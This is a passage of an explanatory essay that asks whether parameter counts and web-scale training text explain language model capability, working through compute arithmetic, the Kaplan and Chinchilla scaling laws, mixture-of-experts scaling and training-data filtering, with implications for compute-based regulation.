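# Whether web-scale text and parameter counts drive language model capability, and what this means for regulating model scale

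## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the opening of a document, a question or a piece of code, it calculates how probable each possible next word is, adds one of them to the text, and repeats the process for the word after that. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use such models. Each model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on the network's parameters, which are numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. Large models whose developers have disclosed their size often have hundreds of billions of parameters, and they are trained on trillions of words of text, much of it from the web.

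Many people attribute what language models can do to their very large number of parameters and the very large amount of web text they were trained on. This explanation also matters for regulation, because some laws place duties on a developer once training a model has used a certain amount of computation. The case for such laws depends on a model's size being at least a rough guide to its ability.

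### Three readings of the claim

The claim runs together three statements that call for different evidence.

Scale may be necessary, meaning that nobody could build a model with today's abilities using few parameters and little text. One small model that matched the leading models after training on little text would disprove this reading.

Scale may also be sufficient, meaning that a developer could reach today's abilities by keeping the recipe fixed and enlarging everything, without further invention. The useful evidence here comes from comparing pairs of models, because if two models of about the same scale differ widely in ability, something besides scale affects ability.

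Finally, scale may explain most of the improvement from one model to the next. Testing this requires estimating how much of each gain comes from size, better text, better methods and later stages of training.

The claim that scale drives capability can be read in more than one way, and people often treat evidence for one reading as evidence for another. For example, language models could need a vast body of text even if nearly all of this year's gains came from better methods. Scale would then be necessary but would explain little of the recent improvement.

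### How developers train a language model

Before training, software called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a collection of web pages with 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. The ratio depends on the tokenizer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's newer tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, up from 3.17 with the older one, so the same English text now comes to about a fifth fewer tokens. Token counts from different developers are so only roughly comparable.

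Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes its steps. The developer starts with random parameters and runs a sequence of tokens through the network. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A formula scores those probabilities against the token that actually came next, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how to adjust each parameter so that the true token would have been slightly more probable. Repeating this many times over a large body of text produces what researchers call a base model.

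The score in this procedure is the pretraining loss, which is the average surprisal per token. If the network gave probability p to the token that came next, the surprisal of that token is −log₂ p bits. A probability of one half gives 1 bit, and a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives 10 bits. A lower loss is better, and developers report it for text that they kept out of training. It is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Kaplan and colleagues use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.

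A token's surprisal is also the smallest number of bits needed to store it so that anyone with the same model can recover it exactly. A model that predicts a text well can therefore compress it well, and Greene concludes that pretraining directly optimizes a model's ability to encode text in as few bits as possible.

Post-training covers all the training that comes later. The Chinese developer DeepSeek described a common sequence in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It first fine-tuned the base model on 1.5 million examples of instructions with good responses, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. Post-training took about 5,000 of the 2.79 million chip-hours that DeepSeek counted. That count covers only the official training of this one model, so it omits the research behind it and the training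 of DeepSeek-R1, a separate reasoning model that produced some of the post-training examples.

Comparisons of model size also need to distinguish dense models from mixture-of-experts models. A dense model uses all its parameters to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain parallel blocks called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and all but the first three work this way. Each of those 58 layers has 256 experts, from which the router picks eight for each token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The model has 671 billion parameters in total, but uses only 37 billion of them, about a twentieth, for any one token.

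### Who has held the claim, and who has doubted it

The idea predates today's language models. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google (2009) urged their colleagues to stop treating elegant theory as the goal, embrace complexity, and use data, which they called "the best ally we have". The computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) emphasized computation instead. He argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten the alternatives by a large margin because computation keeps getting cheaper. His argument does not depend on web text or parameter counts, although people often cite it in support of both.

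In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted formulas, now known as scaling laws, that give loss as a function of scale. By scale they meant the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the amount of compute. Loss depended strongly on these and only weakly on the shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width. They expected larger models to do better still.

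The most striking demonstration came a few months later, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues described their approach as a fairly straightforward enlargement of the earlier one. GPT-3 could take on a new task from a few examples in its input, with no further training, and on one trivia test it matched or beat systems that developers had tuned for it. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), researchers who met to discuss GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came "merely from scaling" the model and its data.

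It is hard to find better evidence that scale is sufficient than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, because so little else changed. But Brown and colleagues also made the training text more diverse, so the comparison is not a clean experiment. They trained eight models of different sizes, from 125 million parameters up, on the same 300 billion tokens, and scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. However, when the number of tokens is fixed, compute rises in step with parameters, so these results cannot separate the effects of the two. Some tasks also stayed hard at the largest size, including judging whether one statement follows from another.

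In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors asked whether language models could be too big. They argued that a system that learns only from the form of text has no access to its meaning, and that a huge sample of the web is not necessarily diverse. Test scores measure how well a model performs a task, so they cannot settle the objection about meaning on their own.

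Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is a prominent current defender of the claim. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a compressor on a very large corpus of data. He published loss figures for OpenAI's own models with the essay. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the figures cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5 and use held-out text from OpenAI's own code.

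Pachocki attributes language models' capability to good compression, a view easily mistaken for the popular claim. A developer can improve compression with more parameters, more text, or a better training method at the same model size, so his view could still be right even if parameter counts had hardly grown.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the figures but objected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss measures only pretraining and so misses at least half the picture. He read OpenAI's own numbers as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception, and that pretraining has since begun to improve again. If he is right, the share of improvement that pretraining explains has changed over time, so no single figure will be accurate for every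 period.

### Counting the computation

Data, compute and parameters have each had their champions, and simple arithmetic ties the three together. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a language model a short rule gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens the network processes in training. Brown and colleagues explain the factor of six. For every token, each active parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which adds four.

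The rule ignores attention, the step in which the network relates the tokens in its input to one another. Based on the formulas in Kaplan and colleagues, the omitted work is roughly n / (12 × d) of the work the rule counts, where n is the number of tokens the network handles at once and d is its width, the count of numbers that represent each token. GPT-3 has n = 2,048 and d = 12,288, so the omission is about 1.4%. It grows when developers train on much longer inputs.

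For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³ because they used a more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which agrees with the training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

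For DeepSeek-V3, N has to be the 37 billion active parameters. This is the usual convention for mixture-of-experts models, and *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, follows it. With 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, which is eighteen times too high and would wrongly place the model above Llama.

The table adds two older models from DeepMind, Gopher and Chinchilla, with inputs from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

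| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute by the rule (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

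"Scale" can mean a model's parameter count, the number of tokens it was trained on, or the compute used to train it. These don't always rise together, so calling one model larger than another is unclear unless the measure is specified. DeepSeek-V3 has two thirds more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, but its training took less than a tenth of the compute. Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla, but the two took almost the same compute to train because Chinchilla was trained on four times as many tokens.

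The amount of text can also differ from D. In their standard runs, Kaplan and colleagues trained on about 131 billion tokens from a collection of only 23 billion, so they used each page nearly six times. Compute includes every pass, so it does not show how much distinct text the model had to learn from.

The rule is only as accurate as its inputs. The research group Epoch AI, whose database underlies Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, counts pretraining and later fine-tuning together. It prefers to count operations when the developer has disclosed enough detail, and otherwise estimates from hardware, cost or benchmark scores. Its most confident estimates still have a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction, and its speculative ones a factor of about thirty. Even the parameter count is disputed for many leading models.

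DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B are old models by now, but their makers disclosed the numbers, so the pair offers a first check on whether scale is sufficient. Llama was trained with more than eleven times as much compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares the two base models under the same conditions. DeepSeek-V3 scored 61.6 against Llama's 49.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64.4 against 52.8 on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. Llama did better on some tests of English reading, and it predicted a standard collection of text very slightly better, at 0.542 bits per byte against 0.548. DeepSeek was testing its own model and had raised the share of mathematics and code in its training text, so the margins may overstate its model's advantage. Even with a generous allowance for that, compute alone does not explain the result.

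## What does a model gain from more parameters and more text?

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B differ in architecture, training text and training method as well as in scale, so comparing them cannot show what scale contributes. Since 2020, researchers have isolated the effect of scale better by training many models with one recipe, changing only the number of parameters and tokens, and recording the loss each time. Their results are the best evidence that scale causes models to predict text better, but they also show that a developer can lose most of the benefit of added parameters by training on too little text.

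### The first measurements

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They did not count the embedding parameters, which turn each token into numbers that the network can process, and this choice later proved important.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" measured the effect of size by training models of many sizes on the full dataset until further training gained almost nothing. It measured the effect of text by training a single design on subsets of different sizes, stopping each run when the loss on unseen text no longer fell. Both relationships followed a power law, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and doubling the text cut it by about 6%. These gains shrank if only one input grew. An eightfold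 increase in parameters needed roughly five times as much text to avoid this.

A developer with a fixed amount of compute must trade parameters against tokens, because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that large models reach a given loss after training on less text than small ones do. They concluded that a developer should train a very large model and stop well before its loss levels off. In their fit, the best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. A developer with ten times the compute would therefore use about five times as many parameters but only about twice as many tokens.

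Developers followed this advice. By early 2022 they had built dense models as large as Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, but had trained most of these models on about 300 billion tokens, no more than GPT-3 was trained on.

### Chinchilla

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues repeated the exercise with more than 400 models. The models had from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

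"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used three methods to estimate the best way to split compute between parameters and training tokens. One method fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of several sizes at each budget, giving each model as many tokens as the budget allowed. At every budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size. Smaller models could not make full use of their text, and larger ones had seen too little of it. The best number of parameters grew with compute C as C^0.49, and the number of tokens as C^0.51. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46 for parameters. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore use roughly three times as many parameters and three times as many tokens, which keeps the ratio near 20 tokens per parameter.

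The team then tested the prediction at full size. They estimated that the best model for the compute DeepMind had spent on Gopher would have 40 to 70 billion parameters, and they trained Chinchilla with 70 billion. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher averaged 54.4%.

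The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher is not perfectly controlled. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and slightly altered the tokenizer and the mix of text. In smaller tests, the new optimizer alone lowered the loss. They also warned that Chinchilla's larger body of training text was more likely to contain some of the test material. A smaller comparison avoids most of these problems. At 10²¹ FLOP, they trained a model with 2.80 billion parameters, the size their own results favored, and one with 4.74 billion, about the size Kaplan's results favored. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

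One model outperformed another that had four times as many parameters, using about the same compute. This is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that more parameters make a better model. Without a token count, a parameter count is a poor guide to how good a model is.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then lower it gradually. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, designed for about 130 billion tokens, so a shorter run ended before the learning rate had come down. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still gives a version of this explanation, attributing Kaplan's result to extrapolation from the early part of unfinished runs.

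Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation directly in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced Kaplan's experiment with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and then corrected one feature at a time. The table gives the exponent for parameters after each correction on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text.

| Setup | Best parameter count grows as |
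|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | C^0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | C^0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for smaller models | C^0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | C^0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, no decay | C^0.50 |

Kaplan's own exponent was 0.88 before a correction for batch size, the amount of text processed between adjustments, lowered it to 0.73. Matching the decay to each run, as Hoffmann's explanation suggests, made little difference. Most of the gap came from how compute was counted and from the warmup. The count left out the last layer, which produces the probabilities for the next token. That layer accounts for a large share of the computation in a small model, so omitting it made small models appear to need less compute than they did. The fixed warmup was so long that some small models reached their best stopping point before it ended.

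In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) started from the Chinchilla results, left out the embedding parameters, and simulated training at the model sizes Kaplan had used. They got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. Kaplan's figure was therefore a fair description of small models when embedding parameters were left out, but it misled developers who applied it to models a hundred times larger.

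### The formula, worked through

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their runs in one formula:

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

L is the pretraining loss in natural-log units. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The table applies these constants to their rounded token counts, which differ slightly from the counts given earlier.

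| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Parameter term (A / N^0.34) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Text term (B / D^0.28) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.031, but its extra text lowers it by 0.088. The net reduction of 0.057 means that Chinchilla gives the true next token about 6% more probability on (geometric) average. With these rounded token counts, Chinchilla also used 17% more compute than Gopher, but that explains only about a fifth of the gain. If Gopher were trained on 350 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's compute, its predicted loss would still be 1.98.

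Returns diminish because of the exponents. Each doubling of parameters removes 21% of the remaining parameter term, and each doubling of tokens removes 18% of the remaining text term. The first doubling of Gopher's tokens lowers the loss by 0.044, the second by 0.036 and the third by 0.030, although each doubling takes twice as much compute as the one before. Doubling Gopher's parameters instead would lower the loss by only 0.011.

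Neither input can fully replace the other, because N and D appear in separate terms. If Gopher had infinitely many parameters but the same 300 billion tokens, its predicted loss would be 1.94, about what Chinchilla reached with 70 billion parameters. With unlimited text, Chinchilla's predicted loss would be 1.77. Within this recipe, a very low loss requires both many parameters and a lot of text.

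### What the re-fit changed

The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from the position and color of each dot in a figure. The published formula fitted these runs badly. Its error margins were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann and colleagues had probably carried out fewer than 500.

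There were two causes. Rounding the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the text term about 13% too large, and the fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. They give a predicted loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The smaller model still has the lower loss, but by less than half as much as before. The comparison with an infinitely large Gopher no longer holds, because its predicted loss is now 1.95, slightly better than Chinchilla's. The amount of text still sets a floor on the loss, but the exact value of that floor depends on the fit.

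The more practical change concerns the best split. With compute fixed, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. The parameter term then shrinks by a percent of itself, while the text term grows by b percent of itself. The best split is where the two effects cancel:

a × A / N^a = b × B / D^b

For Chinchilla, the old constants give 0.028 on the left and 0.046 on the right, which would mean that even Chinchilla was trained on too little text. The new constants give 0.028 on both sides. The old formula therefore implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new one implies about 20, in line with the team's other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later re-examined the advice and also found it robust.

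The form of the equation is less settled. The equation adds the two terms, so it predicts that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a tiny model as for a huge one. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which parameters and text interact, as they did in Kaplan's formula. On one full set of training runs, its error in extrapolating to larger models was about a third of the additive formula's, but the two errors were nearly equal for the most distant predictions in that set.

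### Why developers train small models for longer

The Chinchilla ratio gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, compared with 6N in training. Running the model has therefore used as much compute as training it once it has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. A popular model can pass that point, and a smaller model would save money on every request.

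*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) includes the compute needed to run a model when calculating the best model size and amount of training text. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 30 billion parameters and expects users to process 10 trillion tokens. Training a model with 13.6 billion parameters on 2.84 times as much text minimizes the total compute for training and running it, using 28% less than the larger model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends the argument to models that answer the same question many times, which increases the compute saved by running a smaller model.

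Developers have gone far past 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of models released up to July 2025, lists 214 for Llama 3 70B and 554 for Qwen2.5-32B. Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in models with downloadable weights grew by a factor of 3.1 a year from 2022 to mid-2025. Parameter counts could therefore fall during this period while training compute rose.

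Small models keep improving when trained on far more text. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, training the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Its loss was still falling at the end, but more slowly than predicted by a formula fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter. No version of the formula described the smallest model's longest runs well.

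Such forecasts depend on which training runs are used to fit the formula. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested formulas fitted to runs that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters. At other ratios, the Chinchilla formula explained 78% of the variation in loss on average, and Kaplan's formula only 50%. If parameters and tokens always rise together, the data cannot clearly separate their effects on loss.

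### Total and active parameters

So far N has been a single number, but a developer can add parameters to a mixture-of-experts model without adding compute per token, so experiments can separate the effects of parameters and compute. Early evidence suggested that extra experts help less as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that those experiments, like Kaplan's, used a fixed number of training tokens, so they might understate the benefit.

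Later work supports their suspicion. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) varied sparsity, the share of experts that stay inactive for each token. For a fixed amount of training compute, loss fell steadily as sparsity rose. The best models had more parameters in total but fewer active ones, and because each token took less compute to process, the same budget covered more tokens. The benefit did not shrink at the larger budgets they tried. But if memory limits the total number of parameters, an intermediate sparsity can be best, because a small model with very few active parameters does too little computation on each token.

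Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted an extended formula to models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. By the usual rule, two models with 1 billion active parameters each, trained on the same number of tokens, use the same training compute even if one has 2 billion total parameters and the other has 20 billion. If their experts are a quarter as wide as an ordinary layer, the formula's published constants give the larger model a loss about 0.12 lower.

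In practice, hardware limits how many experts a model can usefully have. Each expert takes up memory, and chips have to send tokens to wherever the chosen experts are stored. Sarkar and colleagues calculated that, on a small cluster running for five days, a moderately sparse model would reach a loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest one because the cluster could train it more efficiently.

*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) compared how well total and active parameters predict loss when the number of training tokens is fixed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, total parameters alone scored 0.926, active parameters alone scored 0.641, and total parameters and sparsity together scored 0.983. With tokens fixed, active parameters determine training compute, so compute predicted loss less well than total parameters did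 in this experiment. Some of the difference may reflect which models the researchers chose to train, because a quantity that varies more across a sample tends to explain more of the result.

Extra experts may not change how fast loss falls with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which they mainly change a scaling law's constants rather than its exponents, which amounts to a one-time saving. The number of active experts also matters. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on models of up to 9 billion total parameters, puts the best number at around seven, close to the eight that DeepSeek-V3's router picks.

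Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter is ambiguous for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3 at 22 tokens per total parameter and 400 per active parameter. For Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, the figures are 15.5 and 484. Both models are close to Chinchilla's ratio only if all their parameters are counted.

### Cause and effect within one recipe

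In all these experiments the researchers chose the number of parameters and tokens and kept most other things the same, so they could attribute falls in loss to scale. Comparisons of released models rarely allow this, because developers tend to improve their methods and enlarge their models at the same time.

The same design limits how widely the results apply. When Sardana and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to their own models, which used a different architecture and different text, they got exponents of 0.18 and 0.24 instead of the original 0.34 and 0.28. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warmup and better-tuned settings could each lower the loss of small models by up to 0.5, although the benefit nearly vanished at larger scales. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older type of network, on the same text as their main models. The LSTMs predicted early tokens in a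 passage equally well but did worse on later ones. Researchers cannot use a scaling law fitted to one recipe to predict how much a better recipe would help, or how often they will find one.

Lower loss also does not guarantee better performance on every task, although Sardana and colleagues found that loss closely tracked the average score on a broad set of tests. Chinchilla had lower loss than Gopher but did worse on four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Abnar and colleagues found that, among models with equal loss, the sparser ones did worse at reading comprehension, perhaps because they use less compute on each token. Letting the models write out their reasoning before answering helped the mixture-of-experts models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters.

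## Does it matter which text a model is trained on?

In a scaling law, D is the number of training tokens, so a page of spam adds as much to it as a textbook page of the same length. People who credit language models' abilities to web-scale text often assume, similarly, that only the amount of text matters. Researchers can test this by training the same model on different text with the same compute.

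### From web crawl to training text

Most open training sets begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a nonprofit maintains. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes four steps that seven of the largest open sets share. Developers extract the readable text from each page's code. They apply simple rules, such as dropping very short pages, and remove duplicates. Finally, they run a classifier, a small program that separates good text from average text.

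The Allen Institute for AI published the counts for its pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025). The pipeline started from 104 releases of Common Crawl, the last from December 2024.

| Stage | Documents left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from the crawl | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| Rules on spam, length, repetition and language applied | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
| Exact copies removed | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
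| Near-copies removed | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| Repeated passages removed | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| Documents chosen by quality and topic | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

Those 3.15 billion documents supply 76% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the final mix. Scientific PDFs supply 14%, code 7% and a separate set of mathematical web pages 3%, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply only 0.04%. To set the proportions, the institute trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mix. It then fitted formulas that predict test performance from the mix and picked the mix with the best predicted average performance.

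The AI company Reflection describes a similar process for a much larger model in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Excluding pages in other languages, it had 111 trillion tokens of web text after removing exact copies. Removing near-copies cut this to 53 trillion, filtering rules then cut it to 19.5 trillion, and classifiers to 9.7 trillion. General web pages make up just 40% of Beam's training tokens, code 35%, and science, technology and mathematics 24%, although the last two categories also include some web pages. Web text still dominates in smaller open projects, such as the one described in *OPEN-1B* (2026), where it makes up about 80% of 450 billion tokens.

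The usual rules also discard good text. Some drop any page with curly brackets, because brackets suggest code. Reflection calculated that one standard set would have removed 80–88% of the technical web text it chose to keep.

### The same model on different text

The largest public experiment of this kind is *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which fixed the training recipe at five scales, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and let researchers change only the text. The team provided a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and ran 416 experiments of its own. Its main score, CORE, averages results on 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect result.

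Even the way text is extracted from web pages affects a model's performance. With 1.4-billion-parameter models and the same filtering rules, replacing Common Crawl's extracted text with the output of a stricter program raised the CORE benchmark score from 20.7 to 24.1. Filtering an already cleaned set with a classifier raised the score from 27.5 to 30.2. Keeping only the pages in that set that other sites were most likely to link to lowered it from 27.5 to 26.1.

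How well a model performs depends a lot on which text the classifier treats as good. Models with 6.9 billion parameters had a CORE score of 35.7 when the classifier favored pages resembling Wikipedia, and 41.0 when it favored instructions with answers and forum posts explaining things in simple terms. Li and colleagues also found that people's judgments of quality were of limited use in picking training text.

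Their best set, DCLM-Baseline, keeps 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens. The table compares two other models with 7-billion-parameter models trained on DCLM-Baseline. MMLU is the set of exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher.

| Training text | Tokens | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.28 trillion | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.14 trillion | 44.1 | 38.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8 |
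| Llama 2's text, which Meta did not release | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 45.8 |

Switching between two carefully filtered datasets, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, changed the MMLU score by more than 13 points at the same model size and token count. DCLM-Baseline also scored slightly higher than FineWeb-Edu when it used half as many tokens, and therefore half the compute. The comparison with Llama 2 suggests a gain equivalent to using about seven times the compute, but Meta's training recipe also differed.

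Li and colleagues also trained a model that scored 63.7 on MMLU after training on 2.6 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B scored 66.2 with 6.6 times the compute. That difference in compute probably overstates the benefit of Li and colleagues' choice of text. Meta trained Llama 3 8B far past the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, where returns diminish, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models were weaker at code and mathematics.

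FineWeb-Edu was itself a large improvement on earlier datasets. Its creators had a Llama 3 model grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a classifier on the grades. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), the strict version keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu needed almost ten times fewer tokens to match the MMLU score of one trained on Matrix, another open dataset.

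Multiples this large partly reflect the choice of test. A filter that favors textbook explanations selects text that resembles exam questions, so exam scores may rise more than general ability. When Li and colleagues removed every MMLU question they could find in their training text, the score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7. Copied questions therefore probably don't explain the gains, but the remaining text still resembles exam questions.

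Reflection used a stricter measure. It fitted a scaling law to its old recipe, then calculated how much compute the old recipe would need to match the new one's loss. On general web text, replacing the DataComp-LM classifier with its own was equivalent to using 1.35 times the compute. Showing the model the better pages more often added the equivalent of about 10% more compute. These gains are smaller mainly because Reflection started from a good filter rather than a poor one and measured loss instead of exam scores.

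The training text also affects how well a model with a given training loss does on tests. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) examines how design choices, including architecture, affect the curve that relates a model's loss on its training text to its loss on tests. The training text has the largest effect, while model size and optimizer settings have little or none, so a larger model trained on the same text lies further along the same curve.

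A model's ability in a subject also depends on whether its training text covers that subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), models trained without text on one subject improved more slowly on it as compute grew than models trained with that text. Removing the text was therefore equivalent to a larger loss of compute at larger scales.

### Rewritten text, and when to show it

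Since 2024, developers have increasingly added synthetic text to training data. Usually, one language model rewrites web pages, for example as tutorials or questions and answers, and another model is trained on the results. Meta's *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) draws on more than 1,000 models. With larger amounts of text, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on rewritten text were no faster, and those trained only on synthetic textbooks did worse on many subjects.

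DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reported in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that training was up to 7.7 times faster with its synthetic text than with RedPajama, an early open dataset that also did poorly in Li and colleagues' comparison. Training was 2.7 times faster than with a newer synthetic dataset.

Neither multiple should be read as a pure saving, because rewriting takes compute too. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, added it to the bill:

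C = 6 × N × D + 4 × M × R × D

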